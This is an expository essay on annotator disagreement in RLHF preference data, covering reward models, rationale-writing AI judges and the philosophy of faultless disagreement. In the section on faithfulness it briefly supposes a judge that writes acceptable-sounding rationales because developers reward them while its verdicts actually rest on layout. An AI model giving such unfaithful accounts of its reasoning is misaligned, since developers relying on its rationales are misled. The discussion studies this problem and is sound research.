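# Annotator disagreement and the question of a single correct rationale for a preference verdict

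## Preference labels, AI judges and their rationales

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's choices between responses. People read a prompt and two responses and mark the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the language model. RLHF suits goals that are hard to write down as a rule, and Lambert gives this as the main reason it emerged in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

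Annotators, the people who choose which response is better, often disagree. Many newer reward models are language models that write a rationale, or explanation, before they choose. Some developers now train these models on the rationale as well as the choice, which requires some idea of what a correct rationale would be. It is not obvious what would make a rationale correct if the annotators were split, or agreed for different reasons.

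### Collecting a preference pair

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, usually both from language models. In one pair from the public dataset MultiPref, the prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Response 1 goes through a numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style, in 356 words. Response 2 says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate disagreement over verbosity.

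An annotator's verdict on this pair is Response 1, Response 2 or a tie. In MultiPref, the annotator also marks the better response as significantly or only slightly better. The dataset has 10,461 pairs with four annotations each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

Annotators for HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the preference is the difference between the two scores. For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale has no middle step, so annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. They also had to justify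 their choice in one or two sentences. Most preference datasets contain only verdicts, so these justifications are useful for studying why people chose as they did.

Lambert points out that the chosen response in a preference pair is only better than the one shown next to it, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference data with the labels in a mathematical dataset, noting that people judge preferences under instructions, under time pressure and from within a culture, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. Wang and colleagues told annotators of computer code to check for sufficient comments, so part of what looks like taste in that dataset comes from the guideline.

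Suppose three annotators, Ann, Ben and Cem, compare the necklace responses. The annotators and their reasons are invented, but the prompt and the two responses are real.

| Annotator | Verdict | Does Response 1 cover what the asker needs? | Is Response 1 a suitable length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Response 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Response 2 | Yes | No, it is far too long |
| Cem | Response 2 | No, it misses what the asker needs | Yes |

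Ann thinks someone buying a present wants to hear about the considerations, and that 356 words is about right for that. Ben accepts the content but would not read that much to choose a necklace. Cem would happily read a long answer, but not this one, because it covers many factors and still leaves out what the asker needs. Ben and Cem vote the same way, but each rejects the other's reason.

### From votes to a single label

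Response 2 won two of the three votes, so it is the majority label, the only verdict kept in the dataset after the votes are combined. The full record would be the label distribution, with one third of the votes for Response 1 and two thirds for Response 2. Combining votes by majority is the normal practice in reward modelling, as Zhang and colleagues note, and in language-processing research generally. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) link this practice to the assumption that each item has a "single ground truth".

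Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most with one another, average them and round to the nearest whole number. For example, five annotators might score a pair −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour Response 1. The three closest scores are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33, so the pair enters the dataset as "Response 2 is slightly better". The annotators split three to two, but the label doesn't record the two scores that favoured Response 1. If the three closest scores lie more than two points apart, Wang and colleagues discard the pair, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

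The usual statistic for agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa. It is the rate at which they agree minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For preference scales, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted version, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. A disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" therefore counts far more than one between "slightly better" and "slightly worse".

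Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with the disagreements left in. The figure for HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.890. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control, which may well have helped, but also the filtering, which would reduce the five made-up scores above to 1, 1 and 2 before the calculation. The 0.890 was therefore measured on data selected for agreement, and it is poor evidence of how often people agreed when they first saw the pairs.

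### What a reward model learns from the label

The standard reward model reads a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with verdicts, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it.

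Training makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the model by reducing a loss, which for each pair is −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Lambert writes that most developers reduce the annotators' scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the strength of a preference usually doesn't affect the loss.

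If the developer trains on the majority label for the necklace pair, there is one training example, in which Response 2 wins. A wider gap always lowers the loss on that example, so training on it alone pushes the predicted probability for Response 2 toward 1. If the developer instead enters all three votes as separate examples, two favour Response 2 and Ann's favours Response 1. The total loss is then lowest when the predicted probability for Response 2 is two thirds, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.69. This calculation treats the pair on its own, but a real model has to fit thousands of pairs with the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual vote, the models still favoured one response on divisive pairs about as firmly as on pairs where people agreed.

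Neither version has any place for reasons. Ben's vote and Cem's vote are the same training example twice.

### Judges that write before they choose

A judge here is a language model that compares or scores responses. The simplest kind needs no special training. A developer gives an ordinary language model the prompt, the two responses and some instructions, much as they would a human annotator. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment costs under a cent.

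He also reprints one of the most influential sets of instructions, from a chat evaluation called MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the model must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then write a short explanation comparing the two responses before it gives a verdict of A, B or tie. It must also not let the length of the responses influence its evaluation, a rule meant to counter judges' tendency to favour longer answers. But this rule, applied literally to the necklace pair, excludes Ben's only reason for his verdict.

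A generative reward model is a judge trained to write a rationale and then a verdict, and its verdicts serve as the reward in training another model. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) gave an early recipe in *Generative Reward Models*. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had it write reasoning and a verdict for each pair in a preference dataset, and compared the verdicts with the dataset's labels. In one version they trained the model only on the texts whose verdicts matched the labels, which barely helped. In a better version they also used the failures, training the model to favour texts whose verdicts matched the labels over texts whose verdicts did not. Accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, rose to 73.9%, level with a Bradley-Terry model, and the judge outperformed the Bradley-Terry model on a benchmark of unfamiliar material.

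In one of their examples, a user asks for the names of two ocean animal species. Assistant A answers "Dolphin and shark." Assistant B names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge goes through the MT-Bench criteria one by one, finds B more detailed on several, and picks B. The trained judge also finds that A lacks depth, but then notes that the user asked for two species and B gave three, and picks A. Both judges find that B offers more, but they differ on whether more is better. Here the number in the prompt more or less settles that question, whereas the necklace prompt specifies no length.

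AI judges seem to give more accurate verdicts when they write out their reasoning first. When Mahan and colleagues prompted the untrained model to reason before answering, its accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 52% to 68%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared trained judges that reason first with trained judges that only answer. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every model size tested, though the margin varied.

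*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that reads a prompt and two responses and generates a text, from which a fixed rule extracts the verdict. *R-Align* calls this text a judgment, while *ConsistRM* (2026) calls it a critique. Under outcome-only training, the judge receives a reward of 1 if the extracted verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, regardless of what else the text contains.

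Lai and colleagues give an example of how outcome-only training can reward a poor rationale. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathises and offers some steps for recovering, while Response B explains the role of the amygdala and advises more practice. A judge picks A, which matches the label, but explains that A has a bulleted list and is easier to scan. That rationale earns full marks under outcome-only training. *Judging the Justification* (2026) makes the same general point, that a correct verdict does not guarantee a sound justification. Some developers have responded by scoring the rationale too. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, for example, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a judge for giving the same reasons as a human annotator.

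### What should the rationale explain?

It is easy to agree that the bulleted list is the wrong reason in the frozen presenter example, but the necklace pair is harder. A judge that outputs "Response 2" has matched the majority label. To score what the judge writes before that verdict, a developer needs a reference rationale, a text to treat as the right one. But Ann, Ben and Cem give three different accounts of the same two responses, and a rationale could explain at least three different things.

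The rationale could explain the majority verdict that Response 2 is better, perhaps because Response 1 is far too long for the question, misses what the asker needs, or both. Ann's opinion would then appear, if at all, as a consideration that the others outweigh.

A rationale could also explain the 2-to-1 split. It would then read more like a report on the annotators: two prefer Response 2, one because of Response 1's length and the other because of its content, while the third finds the longer answer useful and well proportioned. The verdict would be one third for Response 1 and two thirds for Response 2, and a developer who needs a single winner would have to derive it from those shares.

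Or the rationale could explain one person's view. A rationale for Ben would be that Response 1 covers the material and that its only fault is its length. One for Cem would support the same verdict but justify the length. Someone would have to tell the judge whose view to take, because a rationale for Ann would have to favor Response 1, against the majority label.

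## When disagreement between annotators is error and when it is not

Whether a rationale should account for Ann's vote for Response 1 depends on why she cast it. If she clicked the wrong button, there is no reason to explain, but if she meant it, a rationale that ignores her vote omits the view of a third of the annotators. The dataset doesn't distinguish between these cases because it records the same vote in both.

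Two of the four main sources of disagreement between annotators are error and unclear tasks. An error is a verdict that rests on a mistake, such as a wrong click, a misread instruction or a false belief that broken code works. When a task is ambiguous or underspecified, annotators can answer different questions without misreading anything. For example, someone asking about necklaces may want a quick answer or help thinking the question through, and annotators can't tell which from the prompt.

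Annotators can notice the same things and care about them in the same way but still disagree because their thresholds differ. Two annotators might both find Response 1 slightly long, but one marks it down while the other declares a tie. Annotators also have different tastes and values. Ben does not want to read 356 words about necklaces, and a closer look at Response 1 would not change his mind.

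The causes of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Ben might have a different taste from Ann, or just a lower threshold for "too long", and it is unclear what would settle the question. The remedies are easier to distinguish. More careful work reduces errors, a fuller prompt removes ambiguity, and a definition with examples can bring thresholds closer together. A difference in taste would remain after all of these, although a developer can overrule it.

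### From noise to human label variation

For a long time researchers treated nearly all disagreement as error and considered a dataset good when its annotators gave the same answers. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that this practice rests on a fallacy, the ideal of a single truth for every item. They claimed that outside mathematics truth is relative and closely tied to agreement. In their approach, which they called crowd truth, researchers give the same sentence to many people and treat the spread of answers as a measure of the range of reasonable interpretations.

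Plank (2022) introduced the term now in use, "human label variation", in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The term covers ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, real differences of opinion and questions with several right answers. It excludes errors, which she attributes to causes such as attention slips. She also accepts that a majority vote makes sense where people mostly agree, as on whether an image contains a bird.

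Perspectivism recommends that models take in diverse viewpoints without collapsing them into one gold label. Xu and Jurgens credit Cabitza and colleagues with formalising it in 2023. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) describes it as the view that annotations should reflect the judgments of individual annotators. This protects a lone dissenter more than Aroyo and Welty's theory did, because treating truth as a matter of agreement gives little reason to count a label as true when only one person chose it.

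### Why annotators disagree about AI responses

Most of this debate grew out of tasks such as detecting hate speech. For preference data, the most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who analyzed the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They call a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they count a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

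By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The rule is fairly loose, since one strong vote for Response 1 and one slight vote for Response 2 are enough. Zhang and colleagues also count the pairs where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, which are 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 therefore has more pairs with strong opposing preferences, even though it has less disagreement overall. These figures are consistent with the low kappas for both datasets.

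Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed, and identified ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently labelled the causes in another 50 pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several.

| Cause | What divides the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
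| Verbosity | How much detail, explanation or example to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings, and how | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to hold back on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as impossible | 4% | 4% |
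| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or degenerate content in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to a little over 160%, so the average diverging pair has about 1.6 causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of underspecification, because two different responses to it are both reasonable. One introduces itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other prints a command prompt and waits.

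Most of the table concerns taste, but the refusal rows also involve values and thresholds. These rows also show how much the frequencies depend on the prompts. Disagreement over safety and over which of two refusals is better is common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, presumably because few HelpSteer2 prompts invite a refusal.

The errors in the last row are errors in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. An annotator may have missed one, which is a mistake, or may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, which is a judgment about how much accuracy matters. The taxonomy has no category for a careless click. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotation errors, and Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite them for the claim that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the cases,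 but the 14% and 24% are neither rates of annotator error nor an upper limit on it.

The causes are also the researchers' inferences about why the annotators chose as they did. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the exact set of causes, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.68 and 0.62 in a version that gives partial credit for overlapping sets. The study is good evidence that sensible people could disagree about these pairs for sensible reasons, but weaker evidence that the annotators did so.

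### Testing for error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model that makes the difficulty plain. They write the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the shared reading of the item, and δ_ij is the annotator's own stable departure from that reading. β_j is how hard or ambiguous the item is for everyone. ρ_i covers the annotator's habits across items, such as strictness or a gap in knowledge, and σ_ijt covers temporary noise, such as tiredness. The function f turns these terms into a label. Ann's taste for detail belongs in δ, and a slip of her finger in σ. Thresholds can go in δ, or in ρ if an annotator is strict about everything.

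If Ann votes only once on the necklace pair, nobody can separate δ from σ, so a test for error has to collect more than that one vote. Researchers have tried collecting explanations, highlighted words and repeat votes, all on labelling tasks other than choosing between AI responses.

#### Asking annotators to judge their own explanations

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators (three master's students and the paper's first author) labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

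At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the label-explanation pairs for an item without names, including their own, which they may have remembered. In ordinary adjudication, annotators discuss an item until they settle on one label, and any label that changes counts as an error, so someone who gives in to the group looks the same as someone who noticed a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators judge separately and anonymously to limit pressure from the group.

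VariErr NLI defines a label as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents and not $5. On second reading, they rejected this explanation because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, but the label still counts as an error because the only annotator who gave it had rejected their own explanation.

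Later papers disagree about the role of language models in this study. Xu and colleagues describe it as using them to tell errors from variation, whereas Sarumi and colleagues attribute both rounds to the human annotators. The original paper supports Sarumi and colleagues, since people wrote every explanation and made every validity judgment used to define an error. The study then tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could find the errors that the annotators had already identified.

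In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels were errors, about 15%. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the rejected labels were removed. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, though removing explanations that most other annotators reject is bound to raise agreement. Items still had 1.28 labels on average after this filter. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so none of these rates would carry over to ordinary data.

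The study's most useful result for preference data may be about minority votes. When labels were ranked by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, well above the 15% expected by chance. Being outvoted is therefore some evidence of a mistake, but at least one annotator still stood by each of the other 58 labels. A ranking based on votes from 100 crowdworkers did worse, with 35 errors in the top 100. Ranking by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations found 47. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, found 46, but did much worse than the human judges over the ranking as a whole.

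The method catches slips better than it catches false beliefs, because an annotator who misunderstands a word may approve the same bad explanation twice. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed one check or the other, 92 were approved by the annotators who wrote them and rejected only by colleagues. Those annotators may have been wrong, or they may have had a different standard for what a premise leaves open, and the procedure can't show which.

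On the necklace pair, the equivalent would be to show Ben his rationale, "far too long", a month later without his name on it, and ask whether it still makes sense as a reason to prefer Response 2. He would probably say yes. Ann might too, which would suggest that people can accept a reason without sharing the verdict.

#### Whether the disagreement comes from the items or the people

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data under two definitions of error. When they counted a departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. A strong link is unsurprising, because they derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations. When they instead counted an error only where annotators rejected their own earlier explanation, the odds for ambiguous items were about two thirds of those for other items, so annotators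 were, if anything, more comfortable with their choices on the items that divided them.

Chew and colleagues also modelled who accepted whose explanations. Acceptance varied greatly between the people judging (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale) and almost as much between items (0.97). Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's explanations more than the judge's strictness or the item's difficulty would predict (0.48). The researchers take this as support for stable individual readings over a single shared truth. They call it evidence, not proof, because two people may agree consistently just because they share a shortcut or the same training. That caution is sensible with four annotators. The largest of these figures also reflects how lenient each person was, which looks more like a difference in threshold than in what people take the sentences to mean.

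Another NLI study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), also allowed several labels per item, and annotators chose just one in 83% of responses. Much of the variation therefore came from people with clear but different judgments, and less from people who were torn. The items may still have been ambiguous, since a reader can settle on one meaning without noticing the other. The researchers had planned to use 12 items with unanimous earlier labels as a quality check, but annotators disagreed on these too. Screening out those who departed from the earlier labels would have risked excluding people who were paying attention.

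#### Comparing the words that annotators highlight

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used the highlights to ask whether people who disagreed had read the post differently. Of the 950 contested posts in the test set, they looked at the 405 whose labels were split between hate speech and offensive.

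The overlap score for a pair of annotators is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number that either highlighted. It is 1 if they marked exactly the same words and 0 if they marked none in common. Pairs who chose different labels averaged 0.586 and pairs who chose the same label averaged 0.568, a difference well within chance (p = 0.770). Some pairs marked identical words and still chose different labels.

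Inattentive annotators would tend to highlight different words, so the matching highlights are evidence against inattention as the main explanation. Muhumuza and colleagues prefer the view that annotators saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for hate. The highlights fit this view but rule out few other explanations. They would also match perfectly if an annotator marked the right words and then clicked the wrong label. Two annotators may highlight the same slur but interpret it differently, one as an attack and the other as a joke between friends. If a post contains only one striking word, there is little else to highlight. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three annotators per post, they cannot separate real differences in threshold from noise.

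They suggest replacing the distinction between offensive and hateful with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, and predict that people would then disagree less. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which finer scales produced more variability than yes-or-no labels, so the prediction may well be wrong.

#### Asking the same person twice

If Ann disagrees with her own earlier votes as often as she disagrees with Ben's, we don't need to assume that she and Ben want different things to explain their disagreement. *Consistency is Key* (2023) therefore argues for measuring agreement within annotators, and its review found that language-processing researchers rarely report it. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators in the 2023 study answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four tasks.

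In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same material for techniques of social influence in two rounds. Alpha between different annotators was 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the second, while alpha between each person's two rounds averaged 0.442. People agreed with themselves more than with others, so some of the disagreement was stable. But their self-agreement was much closer to the agreement between people than to 1, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between annotators came from individuals labelling the same material differently from one round to the next.

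Some of those changes may have been improvements. Annotators with expertise had higher self-agreement than the rest (0.514 against 0.394), and their agreement with one another rose slightly between rounds, while the others' did not. A changed label can mean that the first label was a mistake, that the second was, or that the annotator learned something between rounds.

Even experts' judgments change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had experts score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and all the others moved by exactly one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a single expert divided three Sumerian myths at much the same places months apart but gave the parts different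 labels. The sequence of labels was similar but shifted by a step. In both studies, people seem to have kept their general view of the material but changed where they drew the line between neighbouring labels.

On preference scales, the line between "slightly better" and a tie could also drift. A switch from "much better" to "much worse" would be harder to explain that way. Repeat votes on preference pairs could show which kind of change is common, but would require paying people to do the same work twice.

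### When the designer sets the standard

All these tests are meant to find the annotator's considered opinion, but a dataset's designer may want something else, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which discourages this and has everyone apply one standard. The descriptive approach suits a developer who wants to survey or model different beliefs, while the prescriptive approach suits one who wants a model to apply a single belief consistently.

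A prescriptive scheme defines any departure from its standard as an error. Ben's vote against Response 1 would therefore be an error under the MT-Bench rule on length, even if his dislike of long answers is sincere and stable. The same vote would be valid if the instructions had asked which response he would rather receive.

A developer can have sound reasons to prescribe one standard for annotators. A company that wants its model to handle dangerous requests in one way does not want the outcome to depend on who labelled the data. Zhang and colleagues note that developers may choose a fixed policy precisely because people disagree, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the model should refuse. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to datasets whose creators never decided whether to prescribe a standard or record annotators' own views. Such datasets are partly subjective and serve neither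 purpose well.

Still, a standard settles only the questions it covers. The HelpSteer3-Preference guideline on code comments uses the word "sufficient", which leaves annotators to decide the threshold. Two people could follow that guideline carefully and disagree. The developer would have to add a rule after the fact to call the outvoted annotator mistaken.

Chew and colleagues want researchers to look at the pattern of disagreement first, and to use a single true label only where annotators behave as though they are measuring the same thing. Developers can use their diagnostic to detect when annotators are not following a common standard, but not to decide whether to impose one, because that depends on what the model is for.

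### Whether variation is worth keeping for its own sake

Xu and colleagues think researchers have moved from treating variation as noise to treating it as a signal that improves models. They think researchers should now treat it as an end in itself, a *Selbstzweck*, because it embodies the plurality of human values. People increasingly turn to language models for information and advice, and the models can affect their decisions and political beliefs. A dataset that contains only majority labels presents these influential models with an artificial consensus.

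Keeping annotators' disagreement in the training data is not always useful. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of a hate speech classifier. Accuracy on contested posts was 57.9% with majority labels, 57.7% with label distributions and 54.5% with a separate output for each annotator, so keeping the variation did not improve accuracy and may have hurt it. It did reduce the classifier's confidence when it confused offensive posts with hateful ones. Average confidence on those mistakes fell from 0.71 with majority labels to 0.50 with separate outputs. A developer who cares only about accuracy would use majority labels, but one who accepts the argument of Xu and colleagues would still have a reason to keep the individual votes.

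Their argument is more convincing for some disagreements than for others. Whether a model should explain how to discipline a pet physically is a question of values, and people who are outvoted have a legitimate complaint if their view is left out. Leaving out a preference for headings over numbered lists seems to do much less harm. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in preference data to style.

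Xu and colleagues do not want errors preserved, but they acknowledge that there is no reliable way yet to separate errors from variation. They also accept that some systems may give a single answer. A court has to issue one binding ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions beside it, and they suggest that an AI system could likewise record the views it decided against. Under this approach, a prescriptive developer could decide against Ben and still keep a record of his vote.

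They also ask developers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, because otherwise the variation in a dataset may reflect little more than who was available. Even with careful recruitment, three votes per pair would be too few to show how users are divided. If 90% of users preferred Response 2, three randomly chosen annotators would split 2 to 1 in its favour about 24% of the time. If only 40% preferred it, the same split would occur about 29% of the time.

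## What makes a rationale for a preference correct

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem all voted sincerely and would stand by their votes a month later. Each has a reason, and a developer who wants a reference rationale has to decide whether any of those reasons is correct. "Correct" can mean at least five things, and a rationale can be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

### Five meanings of "correct"

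The table gives each sense a name and applies it to Ben's and Cem's rationales for choosing Response 2.

| Sense | The rationale is correct if... | Ben: "far too long" | Cem: "misses what the asker needs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | its statements about the responses are true | True that it is long (356 words against 53); "far too" is a judgment | Unknown, because the prompt doesn't reveal the need |
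| Support | its reasons count in favour of the verdict | Yes, Response 2 is much shorter | Only if Response 2 meets the need better |
| Faithfulness | it reports what actually produced the verdict | Unknown without a test | Unknown without a test |
| Match | its reasons are the ones annotators gave | Matches Ben, contradicts Ann and Cem | Matches Cem, contradicts Ann and Ben |
| Acceptability | its reasons hold by an accepted standard | Not under the MT-Bench rule on length | Yes under MT-Bench, if the claim is true |

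Cem's rationale has a gap. A fault in Response 1 favours Response 2 only if Response 2 has less of the same fault, and Response 2's 53 words about the recipient's taste may not meet the asker's need either.

Support is a fairly weak requirement. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a judge of AI-generated images and call a rationale valid if it contains enough information to predict the human preference. They tell a large model which image people preferred and have it write a rationale. Then they give the model the rationale without the label, and keep the rationale only if the model recovers the label from it. About 72% pass. On the necklace pair, Ben's and Cem's rationales would probably both pass with the label "Response 2", and Ann's would pass if the label were "Response 1". The test can't determine which of several rationales for the preferred response is correct.

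Passing this test doesn't make a rationale faithful either, because the model that wrote it was given the verdict. A faithful rationale states what actually caused the verdict. To find out whether length caused Ben's choice, someone could cut Response 1 to 60 words, keep the content as close as possible, and ask him again. If he still chose Response 2, something else probably caused his choice. When a judge writes its rationale before choosing, the rationale may influence the verdict, because the judge computes the verdict from a text that includes it. But the judge could also have favored Response 2 from the start because of its position, and then generated reasons that led to that choice.

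A rationale can faithfully report why a judge chose a response and still give a bad reason. In the frozen presenter example, the judge may have picked Response A because of its bulleted list, in which case its rationale accurately described a poor way to choose. Another judge might write acceptable but unfaithful rationales, citing sympathy because developers reward that while its verdicts still depend on layout.

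### The argument against a single correct rationale

Faithfulness has a right answer for each verdict, however hard it is to find, because something caused Ben to choose as he did. It is less clear that there is a right answer about which reasons make Response 2 better. One argument that there is none runs as follows:

1. Two people can disagree about which response is better without either being at fault.
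2. A correct rationale would show everyone that its verdict is right.
3. So verdicts on which people disagree in this way have no single correct rationale.

Ann has both responses in front of her, so if some rationale would show any careful reader that Response 2 is better, she has overlooked or misjudged something and is at fault. Therefore, if she is not at fault, no such rationale exists.

### Disagreement without fault

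Philosophers have argued about the first premise for decades, mostly with examples about food and art. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the artists' work well and have thought about it, and either might make a mistake by changing her mind.

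Kölbel gives a short proof that this is impossible. Let p be "Response 1 is better than Response 2", which Ann believes and Ben denies.

- If p, then Ben believes something untrue.
- If not-p, then Ann believes something untrue.
- It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
- So either Ann or Ben has made a mistake.

Realists accept the proof and hold that Ann or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this treats a dispute about whether sardines are tasty like one about how many people are in the room, although normally only the dispute about numbers makes us check again.

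A milder form of realism, the epistemic account, holds that at least some of these disagreements involve a false belief, even though both people followed the norms for forming beliefs. Hu (2020) defends a new version of it in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also argues that realism about taste can accommodate faultless disagreement. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a similar position on morality, which would matter for pairs where annotators disagree about whether to refuse. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone with all the evidence and no error in their reasoning could still have a false belief. This seems especially puzzling for the necklace pair, because it is hard to say what fact about two short texts a careful reader of both could miss.

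Contextualists hold that Ann and Ben don't really disagree. When Ann calls Response 1 better, she means roughly that it suits her, and when Ben denies it, he means that it doesn't suit him, so both statements can be true. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls the problem with this view "lost disagreement". On this view, two people who differ over whether apples are delicious don't contradict each other, just as a man who says his name is John doesn't contradict another man who says his own name isn't John.

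Some contextualists reply that people in a conversation share a standard and argue about what meets it. MacFarlane answers that people can disagree without being in a conversation. For example, he thought fish sticks were delicious when he was ten, and he now disagrees with his younger self. The contextualist reply also fits annotators badly if they work separately, unless the annotation guideline gives them a shared standard.

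For preference data, the wording of the task settles part of this dispute. If the developer asks annotators which response they would rather receive, the contextualist is right, because Ann and Ben are each reporting their own preference and both reports can be true. If the developer asks which response is better for the person who wrote the prompt, Ann and Ben are making claims about the same person and have more to disagree about.

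Kölbel proposes changing the third line of the proof to say that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *in one's own perspective*, where a perspective assigns a truth value to every proposition. If p is true in Ann's perspective and false in Ben's, they can disagree about the same proposition without either making a mistake. Some propositions, such as the claim that there are 25 chairs in a room, have the same truth value in every perspective, so disagreement about them still involves a mistake. MacFarlane discusses a view similar to Kölbel's relativism, on which the truth of "apples are delicious" depends on the taste of whoever assesses it, but he warns that the relativist has to explain why two people with different tastes are disagreeing and not talking past each other.

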